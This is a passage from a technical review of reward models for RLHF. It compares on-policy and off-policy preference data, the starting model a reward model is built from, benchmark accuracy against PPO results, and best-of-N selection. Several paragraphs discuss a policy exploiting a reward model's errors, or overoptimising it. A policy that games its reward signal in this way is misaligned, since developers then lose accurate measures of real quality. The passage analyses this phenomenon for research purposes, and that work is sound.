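The 0.834 is also the highest of five correlations between variance and the gain in gold reward. The other four, from the Pythia-1B versions, were 0.409, 0.259, 0.391 and 0.279. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these four is significant on its own. The combined measure correlated more strongly with that gain, at 0.892, 0.286, 0.732 and 0.808. Variance was a far better predictor of how fast the policy raised the reward model's own score, with correlations between 0.662 and 0.982, as the theory from the previous section implies.

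Two of the smaller versions help to separate the effects of variance and accuracy. In one, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the preferred UltraFeedback responses, which made its own responses more like the off-policy data. The fully on-policy and fully off-policy reward models then had almost equal variances (0.755 and 0.746) but very different on-policy accuracies (0.702 and 0.567), and the fully off-policy model still came last. Low variance can't explain that result, so the model's incorrect rankings probably do.

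In the other version, they divided each reward model's scores by the scores' typical spread within a prompt, which gave all six models the same average variance at the start. The flattened reward model rose from fifth place to third, as one would expect if flatness had been its only problem. The fully off-policy one stayed last. So both failures described in the previous section seem to occur in practice, and either can happen when the responses used to train the reward model don't match the policy's.

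The experiment was easier for reward models than real use in some ways. ArmoRM both labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies, so annotators couldn't disagree and the evaluation measured the same thing the labels rewarded. But the policies were small and lightly trained, and their responses probably differed from UltraFeedback's much more than a modern chat model's would. The penalty for off-policy data may be smaller when the policy already writes like the models in the public dataset.

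### A reasoning model as the reward model

*RLLM*, a paper from Meta by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, is a larger and more recent test of response match. It replaces the usual reward model with a language model judge that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score. The method, short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model, uses reinforcement learning first to train the judge and then to train the policy on the judge's scores.

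The policy was Qwen3-1.7B and the judge was Qwen3-32B, a much larger model from the same family. To train the judge, Whitehouse and colleagues:

1. sampled 16 responses from the policy to each of a set of difficult maths problems;
2. had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, mark each response correct or incorrect;
3. selected a balanced set of 18,774 examples;
4. trained the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict agreed with the mark and 0 otherwise.

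They then froze the judge and used it to train the policy on 3,000 maths problems whose answers a simple rule-based checker can't verify. They gave the judge no reference answers.

"On-policy-trained" in their title means that the judge learned from the starting policy's responses, which is response match at the start of the run. The term does not mean that the judge kept learning as the policy changed, and it does not refer to GRPO. GRPO is an on-policy algorithm in the textbook sense, but they used it to train every judge, including the ones they call off-policy.

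For the controlled comparison, they trained two more judges from the same Qwen3-32B with the same recipe. They trained one on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they describe as weaker, and the other on responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B. They scored the resulting policies on five sets of competition maths problems. The last column below leaves out one of these, HMMT24, for reasons that follow.

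| Judge | Responses the judge learned from | Average score, five sets | Average without HMMT24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (starting policy) | – | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | – | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained off-policy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained off-policy | Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained on-policy | Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 | 45.9 |

The on-policy judge produced the best policy, 2.3 and 3.0 points ahead of those from the two off-policy judges. Both off-policy judges produced worse policies than the same model with no judge training, even though each had become more accurate on responses like those in its own training data. One off-policy source was weaker than the policy and the other was stronger, so training examples that were too easy or too hard to judge probably don't alone explain why both did worse.

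Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a web summary of the project, calls on-policy training crucial, which seems too strong for this evidence. Nearly all of the advantage over the Llama-trained judge comes from two of the five problem sets, and on two others the on-policy judge did slightly worse. The largest difference is on HMMT24, where the policy scored 33.3 with the on-policy judge and 26.7 with the prompted one. These scores match 10 and 8 correct answers out of 30, so the difference may be only two problems. Without HMMT24, the lead over the off-policy judges shrinks to 1.3 points and the lead over the untrained judge to about 0.3. Whitehouse and colleagues give one score per condition, with no error bars, so a lead of 0.3 could easily be noise.

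In a second ablation, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge from Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy, on the policy's own responses and found no clear benefit. This judge had response match and the closest possible lineage match. Its accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9% on a balanced task where guessing gives 50%, and the policy trained with it scored 37.8, compared with 38.8 for the policy trained with the untrained judge. The same kind of training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 70.3% to 81.1%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge must be substantially more capable than the policy. On-policy data can teach a judge which errors the policy tends to make, but only if the judge is able to recognise those errors.

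The 11-point increase in the larger judge's accuracy raised the policy's average by only 1.5 points. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest this is partly because the policy can't learn from the judge's scores on a problem when the responses it samples are all correct or all incorrect. Here the flat signal comes from the policy's lack of variety rather than from the reward model.

They say the off-policy judges failed because of poor generalisation to unfamiliar responses. That is plausible, but they tested each judge on responses from its own training source, so the comparison doesn't directly show how well the off-policy judges ranked the policy's responses. The comparison also covers only maths, where each answer is right or wrong. For open-ended chat, they used an untrained judge and left on-policy training to future work.

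### When pairs from stronger models help

The policy's own responses have an obvious drawback as training data, which is that few of them are excellent. *Chasing the Tail* includes a theorem about why that matters. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives out scores with the same even spread but assigns some of them to the wrong responses. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the response that receives score $u$. If training reaches the best policy for the penalised objective, the expected true quality is

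$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

This is a weighted average of true quality in which the weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows exponentially with the score. The top-scoring tenth of responses has about 15% of the weight at $\beta = 1$ and about 63% at $\beta = 0.1$. When the KL penalty is weak (small $\beta$), the outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the responses that the reward model scores highest are really the best. If the reward model gets the top tenth right and everything else wrong, the policy can still be close to the optimum.

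Random pairs of the policy's responses contain little information about the top tenth. Only 1 pair in 100 has both responses from that tenth, so a dataset of 20,000 pairs would have about 200 such comparisons. The policy also produces more responses like these as training goes on. A stronger model can easily supply pairs of excellent responses, but a reward model trained on them may learn features of that model's writing that are unrelated to quality.

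The same paper compares standard Bradley-Terry reward models trained on pairs from the policy (Qwen3-8B-Base), on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or on both. After GRPO with each reward model, the policies had win rates of 26.8%, 22.4% and 30.7% respectively. On HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by experts, they scored 0.304, 0.280 and 0.303.

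On-policy pairs therefore beat off-policy pairs on both measures, as they did in the other two experiments. Adding Gemini's pairs to the policy's own raised the win rate by another 3.9 points but made no difference on HealthBench. The mixture is at least as good as on-policy data alone, which is consistent with the Pythia experiments, where the 75% reward model also did well.

The type of reward model matters too. The main method in *Chasing the Tail* has a language model check each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt. GPT-4.1 drafts the rubric, then refines it by comparing excellent responses from several stronger models. None of these responses comes from the policy, yet the best version reached 0.351 on HealthBench, higher than any of the three Bradley-Terry reward models. A criterion such as "identifies the condition as an emergency" applies equally well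 to any model's response, so the method has less opportunity to learn irrelevant features of the source. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the rubric method also relies on GPT-4.1 to write the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini to check them.

Work on DPO gives less direct evidence. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained Mistral-Base, a model with very little post-training, on preference pairs from either the model itself or the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The Qwen pairs gave clearly better results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been extensively post-trained, off-policy pairs gave worse results than on-policy ones. In DPO, a weak policy can improve by imitating a stronger model's text. A policy trained with a reward model receives only scores, so the Mistral result is not a good reason to train a reward model entirely on another model's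 responses.

### The trade-off

In the main Pythia experiment, increasing the share of on-policy pairs from 0% to 100% raised on-policy accuracy by about 7 points and lowered off-policy accuracy by about 13. Starting from all on-policy pairs, replacing the first quarter with UltraFeedback pairs lowered on-policy accuracy by only 0.4 points but raised off-policy accuracy by 10.2. Replacing the other three quarters lowered on-policy accuracy by a further 6.9 points and raised off-policy accuracy by only 3.0.

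The same pattern appears in all four sets of reward models that Razin and colleagues trained. Replacing the first quarter of the on-policy pairs with off-policy pairs lowered on-policy accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points and raised off-policy accuracy by 6.8 to 15.6 points. A reward model trained only on the policy's responses apparently learns distinctions that don't carry over to other text, and a modest number of pairs from other sources corrects most of that. For a team that already has some pairs from its own policy, adding a public dataset looks like a good way to improve off-policy accuracy with little loss on-policy, provided the policy's own pairs remain the majority.

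The on-policy accuracies above apply only to the starting policy, so how much it helps to include public data in the mixture depends on whether the policy comes to write more like the models in that dataset. The fully off-policy Pythia-2.8B reward model had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five mixtures, but training against it produced the worst policy, so accuracy on other models' responses doesn't make up for ranking the policy's own responses poorly.

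## Should the reward model start from the same model as the policy?

The choice of which model a reward model starts from is separate from the choice of which responses it learns from. Malik and colleagues describe initialising the first reward model from the SFT model as standard practice, so many teams start the reward model and the policy from the same model without deliberately choosing to. Their experiment suggests that this is worth doing for at least one policy, but their measurements don't show why.

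For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta initialised its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. Otherwise, Meta argued, the reward model might favour hallucinations. Suppose a policy writes two answers about when a bridge opened, one with the right year and one with the wrong year in more confident prose. A reward model that never learned the year can only score the answers on their prose, and may well give the wrong one the higher score.

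Meta's argument is about knowledge, most of which a language model acquires in pretraining. It supports using a reward model that knows at least as much as the policy. Starting both from the same model is one way to get that, but a larger model from another company might also know everything the policy knows and more.

A simpler alternative is to start from the strongest model available. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from various starting models and scored them on RewardBench 2. In five of its six domains, a reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing would get 25. With the same combined preference data, the best reward model scored 64.9 when it started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, 68.2 from Tülu 3 8B SFT, 72.8 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 73.3 from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The strengths of a starting model also seem to carry over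 to its reward model. Qwen's models are good at maths, and the Qwen-based reward model scored 71.6 in that domain, while the Tülu-based one scored 57.9. Going by the benchmark alone, a team training a Tülu policy should build its reward model on Llama Instruct or Qwen.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues tested that advice by training the same starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, separately with each of 17 reward models. They used PPO with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a KL penalty weight of 0.05, and took the prompts from the preference data for Tülu 3 8B. They averaged the scores of each policy's best intermediate checkpoint on nine tasks from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite. The starting policy scored 54.1. Tülu 3 8B DPO, which the institute had trained on the same preference data without a reward model, scored 60.3.

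The reward models were trained on the Tülu mixture, the Skywork mixture, or both. The Tülu mixture has about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing public datasets. To train three deliberately bad reward models, the researchers flipped preferences in the Tülu data.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
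|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, data include the Tülu mixture | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama Instruct-based | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu-based, Skywork mixture only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tülu-based, flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of each other, about level with the DPO model. The best policy of all, at 60.7, was trained with the reward model that scored 55.6. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models of differing accuracy did similarly well in PPO.

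The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the matched ones improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. In the most extreme comparison, the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, trained a policy that scored 54.5, while a flipped one with a benchmark score of 21.9, slightly worse than guessing, trained a policy that scored 54.2.

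The groups differ in more than lineage, because the reward models also had different learning rates and numbers of epochs. Seven of them had the same learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁶), trained for one epoch and used unflipped data:

| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
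| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Starting the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of Tülu SFT lowered the policy's score by 4.6 or 5.9 points with both datasets, and by 3.1 or 3.9 with the Tülu data alone. Each comparison kept the prompts and training responses fixed, so prompt match and response match can't explain the drops.

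Chance probably doesn't explain the gap in this setup either. Two pairs of rows have identical settings, and the results within each pair differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. If the starting model made no difference, the three Llama-based runs would take the bottom three places among the twelve runs in the first two groups only once in 220 times. Something other than lineage may still have caused the gap.

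A reward model doesn't have to start from the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine matched reward models started from the final Tülu model, which had already gone through DPO and reinforcement learning, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9. These scores also make it unlikely that extensive post-training alone made Llama Instruct a bad starting point.

### Good at selecting, bad at training

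The best-of-16 scores make the result harder to explain. To get them, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the same model that PPO starts from, to each of a set of prompts from seven benchmarks. Each reward model picked its favourite, and the benchmark marked that response. (The seven benchmarks aren't the same set as the nine tasks, so a best-of-16 average can't be compared directly with a PPO average.)

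All three Llama-based reward models were better than any of the Tülu-based ones at picking from the policy's initial responses, yet they were among the worst at training the policy. In contrast, one of the matched reward models had a best-of-16 average of only 48.0 but trained a policy that scored 60.2.

This nearly rules out poor initial ranking as the cause, though best-of-16 used benchmark prompts and PPO used prompts from the Tülu mixture. A reward model could in principle rank responses well on the first set and badly on the second. But all three Llama-based reward models had trained on the Tülu mixture, so the PPO prompts should have been closer to their training data than the benchmark prompts were.

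Best-of-16 can succeed where PPO fails because it tests little of the reward model's behavior. It can't make any response more than 16 times as likely as it is under the policy. Suppose a reward model badly overrates a kind of response that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that one appears among 16 samples is about 0.16%, so the error would hardly affect the best-of-16 average. A PPO run that samples 100,000 responses would include about ten of them even if the policy stayed the same, and PPO would make the policy more likely to write another each time it rewarded one.

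### Possible causes

Besides accuracy and best-of-16, Malik and colleagues checked one possible cause of the gap, the KL penalty. The gap remained when they reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty. They didn't report reward variance, plot the rewards during training, or test the format of the reward model's input, so several explanations are still open.

The Llama-based reward models might have had low reward variance on the policy's responses. This would fit with the policies ending so close to where they started, and low variance does not hurt best-of-16.

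Small scores would also make the KL penalty relatively stronger. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying every score by about 1.5. If the Llama-based scores had been too small by about that factor, the weaker penalty should have removed most of the gap. This check doesn't rule out a larger difference in scale.

RewardBench 2 provides some indirect evidence against a flat signal. It has one domain, Ties, that takes account of the size of scores, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. With both datasets, the best Llama-based reward model scored 76.4 on Ties and the best one built on Tülu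 SFT 60.6. The Llama-based reward models therefore seem to separate good answers from bad ones well, though Ties doesn't use the policy's own responses, and reward variance depends on those.

Exploitation is another possible explanation. The Llama-based reward models may have ranked the policy's first responses correctly and its later ones badly, as in the example of the rare overrated response. The policy would then have improved briefly before getting worse. Although the PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, they could have missed this improvement if it ended before the researchers first evaluated the policy. A policy in this experiment could evidently change a great deal by then, since with the worst of the flipped reward models even the best checkpoint had fallen from 54.1 to 38.0.

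Even if the policy exploited the reward model's errors, that wouldn't explain why lineage matters, since there is no obvious reason a Llama-based reward model's errors would hurt a Tülu policy more. Reward models may slightly favour text from their own base model, so a Llama-based one might have pulled the policy towards Llama's style. But that shouldn't lower the policy's score by five points, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a capable model.

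A formatting mismatch could also explain the result. Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with markers for the start and end of each turn, and Tülu and Llama Instruct use different markers. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that their PPO code passed the policy's tokens straight to the reward model. If the Llama-based reward models were trained on Llama's format and then received Tülu's, their scores could have become unreliable. Best-of-16 might not have shown the problem, since separate evaluation code could have supplied the right format. In that case, a formatting error rather than lineage would explain why the reward models selected responses well but trained the policy badly. If the researchers used one format throughout, this explanation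 fails. Anyone with the reward models could check by scoring the same responses in both formats.

Developers often initialise PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward, from the reward model, so changing the reward model may have changed the value network too. If so, the Llama-based runs also had a Llama-based value network, and bad predictions from it could have spoiled the updates even if the reward model's scores were fine. Repeating the comparison with RLOO or GRPO, which have no value network, would test this.

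The tuning may also have favoured the Tülu-based reward models. The PPO settings follow those of Ivison and colleagues, who developed them for earlier Tülu models. A different learning rate or a stronger KL penalty might have suited the Llama-based reward models better. Malik and colleagues report only one alternative, a weaker penalty, which would probably make exploitation worse.

Meta's argument about knowledge is the easiest to set aside. Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so they learned the same facts in pretraining. On the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can detect false statements, the best reward models built on them with both datasets scored 73.3 and 74.3, respectively. A Llama-based reward model that lacked the necessary knowledge would have scored lower on both this domain and best-of-16.

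Of these explanations, exploitation and a format mismatch fit the results best, because each would produce good initial choices followed by bad training. A format mismatch can be fixed with a few lines of code, while exploitation would be a reason to avoid reward models from another series even when the code is correct. In either case, a team that has the preference data can avoid the problem by training a new reward model from its own SFT model. In the comparison with both datasets, the reward model trained this way scored about 4 to 5 points lower on the benchmark, but the resulting policy scored about 5 to 6 points higher.

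### Unfamiliar prompts

The two reward models trained only on Skywork data matched the policy's lineage but not its prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tülu mixture. Policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, worse than those trained with any of the nine matched reward models but better than those trained with any of the three Llama-based ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that both mismatches hurt and that a different starting model hurts more.

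The evidence on prompts is weaker than the evidence on lineage. Among the seven runs with the same settings, the policy trained with the Skywork-only reward model scored 1.0 and 1.8 points lower than the policies trained with the two Tülu-only reward models. Two runs with identical settings differed by 1.3 points, so noise could account for much of this. The other Skywork-only reward model, which was trained for two epochs, produced a worse policy that scored 57.0, but no Tülu-only reward model was trained with the same learning rate and number of epochs.

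Switching from the Tülu mixture to the Skywork mixture also changes much more than the prompts. The Skywork mixture is less than a third of the size, and its pairs and labels come from different sources. Its responses probably also match the policy's less closely, because the Tülu mixture includes responses from the policy's own starting model.

These changes affect what a reward model learns to judge. Among reward models built on Tülu SFT, the best one trained on Skywork data scored 62.9 on factuality, while the best one trained on Tülu data scored 74.3. Skywork data produced much higher scores on the Focus domain (93.7 against 71.3), which tests whether a reward model can tell an on-topic answer from an off-topic one. A policy that already stays on topic gains little from that skill, but it may gain more from a reward model that detects false statements.

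Unlike the Llama-based reward models, the Skywork-only ones also made worse choices in best-of-16, averaging 49.2, compared with 53.0 and 53.6 for Tülu data with the same settings. Ordinary ranking errors could therefore explain much of the drop in PPO, even if the prompts played no special role. The matched reward model that averaged 48.0 doesn't fit this explanation, since it still trained a good policy.

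When the reward model started from Tülu SFT and was trained on both datasets, the resulting policy scored 60.4, so the Skywork pairs did no visible harm when combined with the Tülu pairs. Similarly, in the Pythia experiments, adding outside pairs to the policy's own pairs usually did little harm.

### How general is the result?

Malik and colleagues advise basing the reward model on a model of the same lineage as the policy. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained Tülu 3 8B SFT badly with their PPO setup. Because they tested only one policy, they can't tell whether the cause was a mismatch or a fault in the Llama-based reward models, which might have trained any policy badly, including Llama Instruct. Telling these apart would require training a policy from the Llama Instruct series with both Llama-based and Tülu-based reward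 models. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based ones should do better.

The two series also share a base model, architecture, size and tokenizer, and differ only in their post-training. A five-point drop from such a small difference suggests that reward models from unrelated families might do even worse, unless the cause is a format mismatch, which doesn't depend on how closely two models are related. The researchers also trained reward models on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but couldn't use them in the PPO runs because of the tokenizer restriction.

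Malik and colleagues released the paper in 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The later version reports the same 17 PPO runs but adds those 17 reward models' scores on other benchmarks. The scores show that the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2, since a team consulting any of the other benchmarks would have had no warning either. On the original RewardBench, the Llama-based reward models scored 88.6 to 89.3 and the nine matched ones 76.2 to 85.9. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style, the Llama-based ones scored 70.1 to 71.2 and the matched ones 65.9 to 69.1. The Llama-based reward models also scored higher on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and about as well as the best of the matched ones on the part based on human preferences.

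Starting from the same model as the policy isn't enough to make a reward model useful, either. The flipped reward models all did, and the worst of them made the policy much worse. The small judge that Whitehouse and colleagues built from the policy's own model gave no clear benefit.

### Public reward models on several policies

Razin and colleagues ran a second experiment with several policies, which makes it a useful complement. Instead of training their own reward models, they downloaded four public ones and chose them to cover a wide range of scores on the original RewardBench:

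| Reward model | Model family | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | 90.9 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | Gemma 2 | 88.4 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | Llama 3 | 74.5 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | Gemma | 65.4 |

The policies came from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The researchers fine-tuned some of them on UltraFeedback and used Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models as they were. They trained each policy against each reward model with RLOO for one pass over the prompts, and repeated every combination three times. As in their other experiment, they used ArmoRM as the gold reward and put all the reward models' scores on the same scale, so a difference in scale can't explain the results.

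The reward model that gave the largest gain in gold reward depended on the starting policy, which is direct evidence against a single ranking of reward models for every policy. Some further runs on this question used policies of about 3 billion parameters, and others used GRPO instead of RLOO. Neither RewardBench score nor accuracy on the policy's own responses reliably identified the best reward model.

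Razin and colleagues attribute the results to both accuracy and reward variance. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance on every starting policy, and the score it assigned rose the most in training. But it was inaccurate, so the increase didn't carry over to the gold reward.

None of the four reward models comes from the Pythia family, so lineage can't explain differences in how they perform on Pythia policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B is the reward model most closely related to the Llama 3.2 policies, but it also has the highest RewardBench score, so a good result from it could reflect general quality as easily as lineage.

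The two GRM reward models come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same researchers built them with the same method on different base models. If lineage matters, the Llama-based one should have a larger advantage over the Gemma-based one on Llama policies than on Pythia policies. Even that result wouldn't be conclusive, because the two reward models also differ in size. ArmoRM is itself built on Llama 3, so a Llama-based reward model may agree with it more often. That would make the resulting policy look better, whatever the policy's own lineage.

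The reward models also differ in how well their training prompts match those used for reinforcement learning. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the reinforcement learning prompts, so its prompts matched for every policy. The experiment shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. But because the reward models differ in starting model, size and training data, it can't show how much of that dependence comes from sharing a starting model with the policy.

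## When does a reward model from another source work as well?

The main argument against matching is that judging is a general skill. Whether a proof contains an error doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a judge that reliably finds errors in other people's proofs should find them in the policy's too. If so, a team should use the best judge it can get, and matching only makes up for the weaknesses of small reward models. The argument is mostly right when the judge chooses among responses that already exist. It is less certain in reinforcement learning, where outside judges have trained policies successfully but few researchers have compared them with matched judges.

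### Choosing among finished responses

If a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, best-of-N with that model always selects the best of the N samples, whichever policy wrote them. Squeezing the scores of the policy's usual responses into the range from 0.500 to 0.501, in the same order, wouldn't change any choice among them. In policy gradient training, however, the loss of reward variance would make learning very slow, as Razin and colleagues proved.

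In best-of-N, the effect of a reward model's mistakes depends on which responses it misranks. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 3, 2 and 1. One reward model swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two. Both rank two of the three pairs correctly, but best-of-N returns the second-best response with the first model and the best response with the second.

Malik and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts best-of-N results. They ran the best-of-16 test on Tülu 3 8B SFT's responses with 113 reward models, some their own and some from other developers. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average benchmark results of the responses they chose. RewardBench 2 contains responses from about 20 other models, so the ability to judge those models' responses largely carried over to this policy. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the results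 best, and scores in the maths domain predicted maths and coding results well.

A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and the wide range of reward models makes a high correlation easier to get. RewardBench 2 scores are less reliable for choosing between two decent reward models. For example, with the same training settings, the Skywork-only reward model scored higher than the two Tülu-only ones but chose worse responses.

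The study also used only one policy. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger ones, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that choosing among them was a poor test of the reward model. The result therefore supports using a good general reward model for best-of-N with a policy like Tülu 3 8B SFT, but it doesn't establish that the same reward model would be best for every policy.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested two language model judges on medical and scientific questions. The judges were GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded the responses they chose. In all 32 settings, the chosen responses scored higher than a single response, by an average of 7.8 points when the judges chose from four samples and 17.2 points when they chose from 40. The questions came with rubrics, so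 the gains would probably be smaller on questions without them.

Outside judges were less dependable on unfinished responses. In beam search, the policy writes several continuations, the judge keeps the most promising, and the policy continues from those. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 55.1 on a set of science questions when it answered directly. Beam search lowered its score to between 40.5 and 54.8, with both judges and at every compute budget that Zhang and colleagues tried. On medical questions, beam search raised the same policy's score from 52.2 to as much as 66.0. A promising opening is probably harder to recognise than a good answer, and a bad early choice limits all the later ones.

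### Filtering data and labelling pairs

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. In rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2 and Llama 3, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developers fine-tune the language model on the best. The selection step is best-of-N, so by the same argument an accurate reward model from any source should work.

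This has limits. Scores aren't comparable across prompts, so keeping the best response to each prompt is safer than keeping every response above a fixed score. Repeating the filtering also makes it more like reinforcement learning. If the team fine-tunes the policy to reproduce the chosen responses before each new round of sampling, three rounds of best-of-16 can make a response up to 4,096 times as likely, compared with 16 times for one round. A rare error in the reward model then has far more chance to spread.

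The model a reward model was built on can matter when the responses come from several models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight models to 977 prompts. The reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. This bias should largely cancel out when one policy writes all the responses, but a Qwen-based reward model choosing among responses from several models would probably keep slightly too many of Qwen's.

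A judge that labels pairs for DPO has even less to get right, because DPO uses only which response is better, not the size of the gap between the judge's scores. GPT-4o, which is unrelated to the Tülu models, labelled the Tülu 3 preference data, and DPO on those pairs improved the policy about as much as PPO with the matched reward models did. Malik and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o with a labeller matched to the policy, so a matched one might have done as well or better.

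The labels can matter more than who wrote the responses. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B on each of 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, raised the policy's average score the most, from 56.8 to 61.0. The best human-labelled dataset was more than twice as large but raised it only to 58.1. These datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. In a closer comparison, labelling UltraFeedback's pairs by the overall rating instead of the average of the separate ratings lowered the score from 61.0 to 60.3.

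Matching concerns the model that scores responses during reinforcement learning, so a matched reward model can still learn from an outside labeller. The matched reward models in the Tülu experiment learned at least partly from GPT-4o's labels, and those in the Pythia experiments learned from ArmoRM's.

### Larger reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies of two sizes against the same reward model. The larger policy improved less, but its gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence from the starting model, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model's errors any sooner. This mildly supports reusing a reward model on a larger policy, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

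Ivison and colleagues tested the opposite change, a larger reward model for the same policy. They trained Tülu 2 13B with PPO, using reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, each trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mixture of datasets.

| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 56.8 | 46.0 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
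| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

With UltraFeedback data, the larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 but added only 0.6 points to the PPO average. Most of that increase came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The 70B reward model trained on the mixture did worse in PPO than the 13B one trained on UltraFeedback. So a much larger reward model brought no reliable overall gain in PPO, even though it was clearly better at choosing responses. All four reward models started from Tülu 2 models, the same series as the policy, so the experiment tests the effect of size, not lineage.

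A larger reward model also gave only partial protection against unfamiliar prompts. When Ivison and colleagues took the PPO prompts from GSM8K's training set, a 70B reward model raised the policy's GSM8K score from 46 to 62. A 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. But when they trained a Llama 3 8B policy with a 70B UltraFeedback reward model, adding maths and coding prompts lowered its average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below the 61.3 it had started from. The same change lowered the 13B policy's average by only 0.4 points. The larger drop may have come from a single bad run.

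Later experiments change how to read these results. The Llama-based reward models that failed in PPO show that a reward model can be better at selection but much worse for training, which is a stronger warning than a small gain. In maths, however, a more capable judge matters a great deal. When Whitehouse and colleagues replaced an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge with an untrained 32-billion-parameter one, the policy's average rose by 3.1 points. Similarly, the 70B UltraFeedback reward model was well ahead in the table's GSM8K column. Capability probably helps most when a weaker judge couldn't tell whether an answer is right.

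### Judges with reference answers

A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier because the judge only has to check whether two answers are equivalent, without solving the problem itself. That check should depend very little on where the answers came from.

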